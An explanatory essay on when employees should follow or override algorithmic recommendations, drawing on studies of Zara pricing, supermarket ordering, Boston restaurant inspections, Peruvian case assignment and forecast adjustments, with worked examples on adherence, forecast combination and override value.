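# When frontline employees should follow or override algorithmic recommendations

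## What an override is and the two mistakes it can involve

Many firms use software for everyday decisions that employees once made unaided, such as how much stock to reorder, what price to charge, which applicants to interview, and how to answer a customer. Often an employee keeps some say over the result. For example, a store manager who sees a proposed order of 40 cases of bottled water for the weekend can accept it or enter a different number.

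The 40 is a *recommendation*, meaning what the software proposes for one decision. If she changes it to 60, or even to 39, that is an *override*. Her *discretion* is her authority to override, and it can be wide or narrow. One firm may let her enter any number, while another may let her change the order by at most a tenth.

She may have a good reason for choosing 60. For example, she may know that the football club across the road has moved a match to Saturday, which the sales history doesn't reflect. This is *private information*, meaning something relevant to the decision that an employee knows but the software's data doesn't include. Or she may have a poor reason, such as a vivid memory of running out of water last month.

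Her order is a frontline business decision, meaning one of many similar decisions that someone close to the goods, customers or applicants makes in the ordinary course of work. That person doesn't have to serve customers directly. At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, one manager per country sets the clearance markdowns with the help of a small committee, usually every week. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used the company's data from seven clearance campaigns to study when those managers departed from the software's prices. The decision to buy the pricing software is not a frontline decision.

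### Advice, defaults and agents

Firms connect software to decisions in three main ways, and an override means something a little different in each.

In the simplest arrangement, the software only makes recommendations, and no order goes to the supplier until the manager confirms a quantity. Zara's clearance tool is likewise a decision support system that recommends prices to the people who set them.

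Alternatively, the software's output takes effect unless someone changes it. The order for 40 cases goes out at six o'clock whether or not the manager has opened the screen. Her formal discretion may be the same as before, but doing nothing now counts as acceptance. The order log therefore looks the same whether she checked the 40 and agreed with it or was too busy to look.

The third arrangement uses an *AI agent*, a system that carries out the task itself unless a person steps in. It might check the stock, choose a supplier, place the order and rebook the delivery. To override it, the manager has to interrupt work already under way, some of which she may no longer be able to undo. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user in the consultant role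 can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work directly.

Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. This seems right, and it blurs the distinction between software that acts and software that advises. If an employee must approve every purchase an agent proposes, the agent is in practice software that advises.

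### Why firms keep an override at all

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite two pricing failures on Amazon's marketplace as evidence that letting even good software run without human intervention can be risky.

The first concerns *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit flies. In April 2011, two sellers each offered a new copy and set its price with a formula based on the other's price. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the formulas by watching the page. Once a day, one seller reset its price to 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to undercut it slightly, and the other then reset its own to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so they doubled roughly every three days. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then someone noticed, and the next day the cheaper copy cost $106.23. Eisen (2011) observed in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book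 about flies* that neither formula had a "built-in sanity check".

The other failure pushed prices down and did more harm. Between seven and eight o'clock on a Friday evening in December 2014, repricing software used by independent sellers on Amazon's British site cut the prices of thousands of items to 1p. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop in a tool meant to keep prices competitive, and puts some sellers' losses at up to $30,000. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca put the losses at up to £100,000 for many small vendors, citing a Guardian report, *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices*. This larger figure is uncertain because the £100,000 in Digital Trends' *Christmas comes early for UK Amazon shoppers* is the top of one seller's guess, made to the Guardian, at the value of the stock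 customers had ordered from him, and Amazon said it had cancelled most of the orders before they shipped.

Both cases show that a person or a rule must be able to stop a price. They are weaker evidence that an employee should judge every price. A fixed rule against selling below cost, or at a thousand times the usual price, would have caught both errors, and it would have caught the penny prices faster than an employee who was already off work on a Friday evening.

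The better argument for employee overrides is that employees may have information the algorithm lacks. Software with no example of a rescheduled Saturday match in its data can't adjust for one, and no sanity check will flag an order of 40 as absurd. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which people with such private information, combined with an algorithm, outperform the algorithm alone.

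However, letting employees override a tool can reduce its benefits. Zara's clearance tool raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but after the company rolled it out in 2010, managers ignored its recommendations too often for the firm to get the full benefit. Zara still made a strategic choice to let them keep deviating. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding an inventory tool more than 80% of the time a year after it was installed, though that rate alone doesn't show whether the experts were wrong.

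### Four outcomes, two mistakes

Judging an override requires knowing whether the recommendation was correct. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) sorts assisted decisions into four cases, by whether the recommendation was correct and whether the person followed it.

| | Employee follows | Employee overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Good decision | Mistake: overriding good advice |
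| **Recommendation wrong** | Mistake: following bad advice | Good decision: error caught |

The scheme fits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant. An order quantity, however, can be wrong by a little or a lot. If the algorithm recommends 40 cases and customers want 50, the recommendation was too low, but a manager who changed it to 90 made things worse. For quantities and prices, it makes more sense to count a recommendation as right if it would have done at least as well as the number the employee would have chosen instead.

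Researchers have several names for the two mistakes. *Under-reliance* usually means rejecting correct advice, and *over-reliance* usually means accepting incorrect advice, as in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). In older research on industrial automation, the corresponding terms are *disuse* and *misuse*. Lee and See's review of that research illustrates disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. It illustrates misuse with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

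Two tendencies can produce these mistakes. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. *Automation bias* is accepting an algorithm's output even though available information shows that it is wrong. Experiments have documented both, but a single bad outcome doesn't prove either. The manager who ordered 60 for a match that rain then cancelled overrode good advice, but that doesn't make her averse to algorithms. If she accepts 40 and a burst water main sends the whole street out for bottled water, she has followed bad advice, but this isn't automation bias because no information available to her showed that the advice was bad. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace many of the Zara managers' deviations to an attachment to the rule of thumb they used before the software arrived, which need not involve a dislike of software itself.

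### What happens when a firm only raises adherence

*Adherence* is the share of recommendations that employees carry out unchanged. It is easy to measure, and a firm that has paid for good software will be tempted to raise it. Suppose the software is right on 75 of 100 orders, and a manager cannot tell which recommendations are right. At 60% adherence, she overrides 30 good recommendations and follows 15 bad ones, making 45 mistakes. If head office then presses her to follow more recommendations and adherence rises to 80%, she overrides only 15 good recommendations but follows 20 bad ones, making 35 mistakes.

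In general, if a share *p* of recommendations is right and the employee follows a share *a* of them without distinguishing right from wrong, she overrides good advice in *p*(1 − *a*) of decisions and follows bad advice in (1 − *p*)*a*. Raising *a* always makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. The total still falls whenever *p* is above one half. That is why the policy looks like a success, with mistakes down from 45 to 35.

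Whether it is a success depends on what the mistakes cost. With software that is right 75% of the time, each extra bad recommendation followed comes with three fewer good ones overridden. This saves money only if following a bad recommendation costs, on average, less than three times as much as overriding a good one, which is probably true for bottled water but may not be for a recommended price of 1p.

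A recent experiment found a similar trade-off with real people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 adults, none of them professional car dealers, to judge whether used-car listings were reasonably priced or overpriced. All participants received advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for every verdict.

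| Share of all decisions | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Overrode correct advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The richer display mostly made people agree with the advice more often. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, so a firm looking only at accuracy would conclude that the display had helped people judge the advice. The increase in following wrong advice is small, and the differences on wrong advice across the experiment's four displays could be chance (p = .218). The evidence is firmer when Mishra and colleagues pool the displays. Participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among those who did not, a difference that narrowly passes the usual threshold for statistical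 significance (p = .040).

A participant who accepted every verdict without looking would have been right 75% of the time, and no group came close. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word *complementarity* for cases where human involvement makes decisions better than the software's alone, and they found none in this experiment. This isn't enough to conclude that store managers should stop interfering, because the participants received a fixed fee however well they judged, and the model had the same photographs and specifications as they did. A store manager may know something the software doesn't, such as that there is a football match.

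The adherence rate is also a poor measure of decision quality, because it doesn't distinguish overrides of wrong advice from overrides of correct advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which advice is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Every final decision is correct if they override only the wrong advice, but just 33.3% are correct if they override only correct advice. To reduce both mistakes at once, a firm has to help its employees tell good recommendations from bad ones.

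### Trust and adherence

Managers who want more adherence often talk about building trust. *Trust* is an employee's belief that the software will serve the goal, while adherence is following its recommendations. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, instead define trust as an attitude that is based on beliefs about the system and matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Trust influences whether employees rely on the software, but so do workload, self-confidence and lack of time.

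Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, had already named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators switch automation on or off. They warned that this choice is hard to predict because the factors interact and people differ so much. Both papers grew out of work on machinery and control systems and predate language models, but the distinction also applies to the ordering screen. A manager who trusts the software may still order 60 because of the match, while her colleague who thinks it is rubbish may accept every line because there are 200 of them and the shop opens in ten minutes.

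Zara's records suggest that workload alone can affect how often managers follow recommendations. When there were more prices to set, managers of company-owned stores deviated from the recommendations more often, while managers of franchised stores showed a weak tendency to deviate less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca interpret the franchise managers' response as handing the extra work to the tool. Either response would have been hard to predict from a survey of managers' trust in the tool.

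High adherence may not mean that the software influenced anyone. If the manager would have ordered 40 anyway, accepting the recommendation doesn't show whether she relied on it, a point that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes about assisted decisions generally. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the software's answer when it differs from the human one. Suppose the manager and the software agree on 80 orders out of 100, and she accepts the software's figure on 10 of the other 20. Her adherence is 90%, but her reliance by this definition is 50%.

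A firm wants to know whether its employees' overrides improve results. The *override value* is the result obtained with an override minus the result the recommendation would have given. The firm observes only the first of these, but it can sometimes work out the second. Suppose the system recommends ordering 40 cases. If a store manager raises the order to 60 and sells 58, the firm knows that an order of 40 would have left the store 18 cases short. If she cuts the order to 30 and sells out, the firm can't tell how many of the other ten cases would have sold. One remedy is *randomised blocking*, in which the firm cancels a random share of the overrides its staff propose and follows the original recommendations in those cases to learn what they would have achieved.

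## Finding out what staff know that the algorithm does not

Randomised blocking cancels good overrides along with bad ones. A firm can first run a less disruptive check of whether its employees' judgment adds any information to the software's recommendations. An employee's judgment can add information even if she forecasts less accurately than the software.

### When a less accurate forecaster still helps

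Suppose the ordering software and the store manager each forecast how many cases of water customers will want on Saturday. Both forecasts are *unbiased*, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. The software's forecast is typically off by s_a = 10 cases and the manager's by s_h = 15, measured as the standard deviation of their errors. Head office could use the software's forecast alone or take a weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on the manager's and 1 − *w* on the software's.

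Whether blending helps depends on *r*, the correlation between their errors. When *r* is near 1, she and the software tend to be wrong on the same days and in the same direction. When it is 0, her errors are unrelated to the software's. The error of the blended forecast has the variance

(1 − w)²·s_a² + w²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_a·s_h

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s_a² − r·s_a·s_h) / (s_a² + s_h² − 2r·s_a·s_h).

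The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive as long as they sometimes differ. The weight is therefore positive only when the numerator is, which requires *r* to be below s_a/s_h, here 10/15, or about 0.67.

On days when the software's forecast is 10 cases too low, for example, the manager's forecast is about 3 cases too low on average if *r* is 0.2, so moving the order towards her figure brings it closer to what customers want. If *r* is 0.8, her forecast is about 12 cases too low on average, and moving the order towards it takes it further away.

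| Error correlation *r* | Best weight on the manager | Error of the best blend | Error of a 50/50 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 (ignore her) | 10.0 | 11.9 |

At *r* = 0.8 the formula gives a weight of −0.24, which would mean ordering less than the software recommends whenever the manager wants more. In theory, this cuts the error from 10 to about 9.8. Few firms would want to explain such a policy to a store manager for so small a gain, so it is more sensible to ignore her forecast.

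The usual source for this result is *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Bates and Granger and their contemporary Reid with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally. The algebra works for any two forecasts, including a person's and a machine's. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive the result for a company with one sales forecast from its econometricians and another from its regional sales managers.

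The notes also explain how to estimate the weight from past data. For each past order, the firm subtracts the software's forecast from actual demand, and subtracts the software's forecast from the manager's. It regresses the first difference on the second, without a constant, and the slope is the manager's weight. If demand turns out 2.6 cases above the software's forecast for every 10 cases by which her forecast exceeds it, her weight is 0.26. If either forecast is biased, the firm can instead regress demand on both forecasts with a constant, which corrects for the bias.

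Two problems can distort the estimate. Seeing the software's recommendation of 40 may influence the manager's own figure, so she has to write hers down first. Sales also understate demand on days when the shelf empties, so those days need separate treatment.

Even careful estimates of the optimal weights can fail on new data, and often do. Forecasters call this problem the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tries to reduce it. A common response is to skip the estimation and average the two forecasts. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) assessed this rule, "50% model + 50% manager", in five business forecasting situations. In all five, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 (16%) over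 the better of the two.

That is encouraging, but Blattberg and Hoch were working with simple database models in 1990, and better software makes the test harder for managers to pass. If the software's typical error fell from 10 cases to 5 while the manager's stayed at 15, she would be worth listening to only if *r* were below 0.33. Even with the original errors of 10 and 15, a 50/50 blend beats the software alone only if *r* is below 0.25. A firm that replaces its forecasting system should therefore repeat the test rather than rely on its results from the old one.

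Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, look for a similar limit in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant. They argue that when two judges' errors are correlated above a certain level, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better judge. Their example is two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its diagnostic shortcuts. The general idea is plausible, but a firm shouldn't rely on the exact threshold. Their simple formula for it holds for judges who do little better than a coin toss, and their description of highly accurate pairs contradicts the formula.

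A positive weight also doesn't show that the manager should make the final decision. When she replaces 40 with 60, she gives her own figure all the weight. If she did that every day, her typical error would be 15 cases, compared with 9 for the best blend at *r* = 0.2. But a single weight can understate the value of what she knows. Her figure may add nothing on an ordinary Saturday and be far better than the software's on the day of a football match, so it makes sense to estimate her weight separately for days when she says in advance that she knows something relevant.

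### Sorting the reasons for overrides

A low correlation between the manager's errors and the algorithm's shows that she contributes something the algorithm does not. Head office still has to find out what that is, because the right response to an override depends on the reason for it.

Sometimes the reason is that the software lacks information, such as the rescheduled match, or what a warehouse packer can see when an item won't fit the recommended box. If the information comes up often, the firm can add it to the software's data. Otherwise, the firm needs someone to supply it.

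Sometimes the employee is pursuing a goal the software leaves out. An ordering system that minimises the cost of holding stock may propose a huge delivery on the busiest day of the week, when nobody has time to unload it. The manager who moves the delivery is accounting for staff time, which the software ignores, though she may know nothing about demand beyond what is in the software's data. The remedy is to change what the software optimises.

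The software may also have a fault. If the stock record still includes 30 cases stolen in March, the recommendation will be too low every week until someone corrects the record. Correcting it is better than overriding the recommendation each time.

Finally, some reasons don't help the firm. Habit is one, as with the Zara managers who kept to their old pricing rule. Personal incentives are another, since a manager whose bonus depends on sales but not on waste has a reason to order too much. Workload can also lead an employee to choose whatever takes less effort.

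A firm can investigate each reason by asking staff and then checking its own records.

| Possible reason | Question for staff | Check in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | What did you know that wasn't on the screen, and when did you learn it? | Do the changes move towards actual demand, and do they cluster around events absent from the sales history? |
| A goal the software leaves out | What would have gone wrong if you had followed the recommendation? | Do overrides improve something the software doesn't count, such as unloading time or travel? |
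| A fault in the software | Which items does it keep getting wrong? | Do different employees change the same items in the same direction? |
| Habit, incentives or workload | What would you have done before the software arrived? Does either choice affect your pay or your day? | Do overrides follow the old rule, the bonus calendar or the number of decisions waiting? |

Firms with data analysts can measure how much useful information employees' decisions add to the algorithm's, and vice versa. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides a framework for this and a Python library that does the calculations.

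Staff may sincerely give reasons that the records don't support, and may have good reasons they have never put into words. Studies of supermarket managers and restaurant inspectors show why a firm needs both columns of the table.

### Delivery days in five supermarkets

van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined a supermarket chain whose replenishment system proposed orders that store managers could change. They used order, shipment and checkout data for 19,417 combinations of item and store, from five stores.

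The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. How much they moved depended on product characteristics such as case size relative to average demand, shelf space and how uncertain demand was. The researchers inferred from these patterns that managers were taking account of the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that come from having more items in stock, both of which the system ignored.

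Bringing an order forward can be a good decision once handling costs are counted. It can still look like a mistake by the system's own measure, because the goods arrive before the store needs them. The conclusion of a 2007 working-paper version of the study was that "store managers add value".

The researchers then turned the managers' behaviour into a rule that adjusts the system's orders automatically. The rule outperformed the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly while keeping stock for a similar number of days. Much of the value of the managers' overrides therefore lay in exposing a cost that the software could then take into account. Once it did, the chain had less need for managers to correct each order by hand.

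The evidence comes from a single chain, and the researchers inferred the managers' reasons from regressions. A manager may also have moved deliveries partly to make her own week easier. Here, doing so would have helped the firm too, so a personal incentive isn't automatically a bad reason.

### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Goals outside the software were a much weaker justification in a study of restaurant inspectors. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department, which an early version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies as Boston's. A public agency differs from a shop, but this department recorded what employees would have chosen before they saw any recommendations, which business studies often lack.

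In February and March 2016, the head inspector asked each inspector to rank restaurants in the order she planned to visit them. The city then gave each inspector a list that mixed her top choices with those of two algorithms, in random order. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, and it also used data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list but let them depart from it.

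In a later working paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, weighted by seriousness. Those that either algorithm had ranked highly averaged about five more, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the performance of the simple algorithm from that of the sophisticated one, a random forest. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% of those that only the random forest had ranked there and 29% of those that only the simple algorithm had.

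When the city asked why, the most common answer was that the recommendations ignored distance. Reducing travel was a legitimate goal, since the department encouraged inspectors to group nearby visits. But the researchers found that an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer to an inspector than the one she went to next. The inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants, serious violations or popular places where more diners would be at risk. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode recommendations partly to serve other objectives, without improving outcomes.

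Habit may explain some of the rest. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with certain types of restaurant, including older ones. The restaurants inspectors prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms chose. Glaeser and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive. They consider algorithm aversion a less likely explanation, because the department hadn't told inspectors that an algorithm produced the extra names.

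Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, so the data don't show how clean the others were. If the skipped restaurants were unusually clean, following the lists more closely would have produced smaller gains than the results imply. The researchers found no sign that inspectors favored the highest-ranked restaurants on the algorithms' lists, which makes this possibility less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

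The researchers also interviewed officials in other cities, most of whom rated inspectors' discretion as very important. One said that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier as the season approaches and are then more likely to let hygiene slip. This may well be true, and a city could check it against its past inspections. If so, the baseball calendar could go into the algorithm. If not, the city has one fewer reason to let inspectors depart from the list.

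### Matching cases to people in Peru

Some useful information is about the firm's own staff. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where team leaders had traditionally assigned cases to legal analysts. The setting resembles a law firm or an audit practice more than a shop.

In the second half of 2023, the agency replaced this judgment with an algorithm for some of its analysts. The algorithm built each analyst's list of cases using their complexity, legal deadlines and the expected time for each stage. It produced lists for everyone, and the agency then erased the lists for analysts in the control group and had managers distribute those cases as they saw fit. The final sample contained 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

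Analysts in the control group finished 44.1% of their cases by the end of the year, compared with 37.8% for those with algorithmic lists. After adjusting for differences in sector, cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The estimate is shaky because it is significant only at the 10% level, and a test based on reshuffling the assignments gives p = 0.07. Without the adjustments for case and analyst characteristics, the estimated reduction is 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance.

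The most likely explanation is that managers were giving complex cases to people who could handle them. In the control group, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points and not statistically different from zero. The loss in timely completion also appeared mainly among complex cases, but that result is again significant only at the 10% level, and a separate analysis in the paper found no significant difference by complexity.

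Some of the managers' advantage may have been easy to copy, since a better algorithm could have used the years of legal experience already in the agency's personnel records. The records did not include what managers learn by working with someone, such as how well she writes or how reliable she is under pressure. The algorithm was also at a disadvantage because the agency ran it in June, before hiring 34 of the analysts.

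The trial compared managers with an algorithm that replaced them, but didn't test letting managers revise the algorithm's lists. The managers may also have done better than they normally would, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to and could give more thought to each. The trial is most useful to a firm as a reason to ask what supervisors know about their people before automating how work is assigned.

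### How well people combine their judgment with AI

With the best weight, a blended forecast is at least as accurate as the better of the two forecasts it combines. In practice, an employee usually sees the recommendation and decides for herself how much to rely on it, and she may do this badly.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most firms intend when they allow overrides.

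The researchers measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). A firm that compares assisted employees only with unassisted ones will therefore tend to find an improvement, even where the software would have done better by itself.

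The average combines two opposite results: the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

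| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The type of task also mattered. Choosing between fixed options produced losses (*g* = −0.27), while creating open-ended content, such as editing a drafted reply to a customer, produced a small gain (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two types of task is statistically significant, but the gain itself is based on only 34 effects and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

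In the hotel and bird tasks, as in the used-car experiment, the person and the AI judged the same material, so these results don't settle whether the store manager should override. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the experiments may not represent how organisations use AI. Still, the experiments suggest that a firm whose software outperforms its staff should look for evidence that staff have information the software lacks before assuming that a human check will help.

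Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis predate the wide use of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis with only generative AI systems, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). For the 171 effects with data on AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrinks this gap to −0.20.

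For the newer analysis, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual numbers may contain errors. The main finding matches that of the earlier, manual analysis, so it is less likely to be the result of such errors.

The newer analysis also found better combined results when people and AI divided the work than when both made the whole decision. Vaccaro and colleagues had only three such experiments to analyze in 2024, too few to show a reliable gain. The 2026 result is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it. Still, dividing the work suits the store manager. She could report that the match has moved to Saturday and let the software calculate how many more cases of water to order.

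## Measuring whether overrides improve results

A store manager can have private information and still use it badly, so a firm also needs to measure how much money her overrides make or lose. To do this, it needs to log every decision, including those where she accepts the recommendation. Each entry should include what the software recommended, what she chose, who she is, when she decided and what happened afterwards. The software has to keep its original figure when she types over it so that the firm can compare the two.

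### Calculating override value

The manager who ordered 60 cases of water instead of the recommended 40 sold 58. If each case sold earns €3 and each case left on Monday costs €1 to store, her order earned €174 from sales minus €2 for storage, a total of €172. An order of 40 would have sold out and earned €120, so her override value is €52.

Now take a month in which the staff of a small chain handle 1,000 order lines (one product in one order) and override 120 of them. Seventy overrides gain €6 each and 50 lose €12 each:

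70 × €6 − 50 × €12 = €420 − €600 = −€180

Although 58% of the overrides helped, the chain lost €180 overall, or €1.50 per override. With gains and losses of these sizes, two-thirds of overrides must help for the chain to break even. A manager may therefore correctly remember most of her overrides as successful even though together they lost the firm money.

The total becomes more useful when the firm breaks it down by person, by product, and by the size and direction of the change. The chain's month might look like this:

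| Change to the order | Overrides | Helped | Hurt | Override value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 80 | 38 | 42 | −€276 |
| Reduced | 40 | 32 | 8 | +€96 |
| All | 120 | 70 | 50 | −€180 |

These 120 overrides are too few to justify banning increases at once. If the overrides are independent, the total of −€180 has a standard error of about €97 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −€370 to +€10. For a manager with ten overrides, the standard error of her average is about €2.80, nearly twice the average loss of €1.50, so a ranking of managers on one month's figures would mostly reflect luck. A firm that compares enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance, so it should check any pattern on later orders before turning it into a rule.

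Override value also leaves out the 880 recommendations that staff accepted. Some of those were probably wrong, and a more alert manager would have changed them. A positive total means the overrides staff made improved results overall, but staff may have missed many other useful overrides.

### Why the log alone can mislead

The water calculation works because the firm saw how much customers wanted, and they would have wanted the same amount however much the manager ordered. Often the firm sees much less. If a pricing manager charges €25 instead of the recommended €20, the firm sees sales at €25 but not what it would have sold at €20. If a recruiter passes over the top-ranked applicant, the firm learns how the person she hired performs, but not how the top-ranked applicant would have performed.

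Comparing the decisions staff changed with the ones they left alone can be badly misleading, because staff choose which recommendations to override and the two groups differ before anyone changes anything. In data from three manufacturers, reported in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the software forecasts staff left alone missed actual demand by 60.5% on average, while the forecasts staff had raised missed it by 39.6%. On that comparison, raising a forecast appears to cut the error by a third. But the software's original forecasts for the products whose forecasts staff raised had missed by only 29.1%, so the changes increased the average error.

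There are four better comparisons, each of which depends on different assumptions. One uses *quasi-random assignment*, where a rota or queue gives cases to employees more or less by chance, although nobody designed it as an experiment.

| Method | What the firm compares | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts | The software's forecast and the employee's, each against actual demand | The firm sees true demand, neither forecast affects it, and both are forecasts of the same thing |
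| Comparing managers | Results of managers who override often and managers who rarely do | The managers face similar cases and differ in no other way that affects results |
| Quasi-random assignment | Results of employees who receive similar cases by chance | Nobody steers cases to particular people, and the firm can measure the goal and estimate the outcomes it doesn't see |
| Randomised blocking | Proposed overrides that went ahead and those a random draw cancelled | Blocking doesn't change what staff propose, and one decision doesn't affect the result of another |

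### Scoring forecasts against demand

Scoring is the easiest of the four methods, and forecasting researchers have used it most. The best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 forecasts made from 2003 to 2005 at four supply-chain companies based in Britain. They were a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. An earlier version of the paper, from 2006, gives detailed results. The companies' software was simple by today's standards. It mostly used exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past sales and gives recent sales more weight. Staff from forecasting, sales, marketing and production then met to review the forecasts, and at the three manufacturers they changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts.

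For those manufacturers, Fildes and colleagues compared the error of each changed forecast with the error of the software's original.

| Staff's change | Number | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Lowered the forecast | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |

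The top row resembles the invented chain's month. When staff raised forecasts, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a minority of the changes made the forecasts much less accurate. A firm that looked only at the median would have encouraged its staff to keep raising forecasts.

Raising forecasts worked out much worse than lowering them, which *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) attributes to optimism, reinforced by the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers measured error. A forecast of 40 when demand is 10 has an error of 300%, while a forecast of 10 when demand is 40 has an error of only 75%. Averages of percentage errors therefore count overestimates more heavily, and raised forecasts are more likely to be overestimates. The share of changes in the wrong direction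 doesn't have this problem, and it was still 6 percentage points higher for raised forecasts. So the difference is probably real but smaller than the averages suggest.

The size of the change also mattered. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, and small ones often reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take some courage, so people make them only when they have good information, whereas many small changes are tweaks by people who want to show they are doing their job. But size is not a reliable guide by itself. In a case study of 703 overrides published by MIT, the smallest quarter did little to improve accuracy, larger reductions tended to help, and larger increases made forecasts worse. The MIT account links those increases to pressure to meet financial goals.

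Fildes and Goodwin also estimate what would have happened if the manufacturers had banned staff from raising forecasts. They say staff's changes would then have cut the average error by over 20 percentage points, instead of the actual 3.6. The two figures don't seem comparable, because the 3.6 is the average across all 7,405 changed forecasts, while the 20 matches the average for the 3,392 that staff lowered. Averaged over all 7,405, the reduction under a ban would have been about 9 points. That is still more than double the actual reduction, but Fildes and Goodwin don't think a complete ban would be realistic for most firms.

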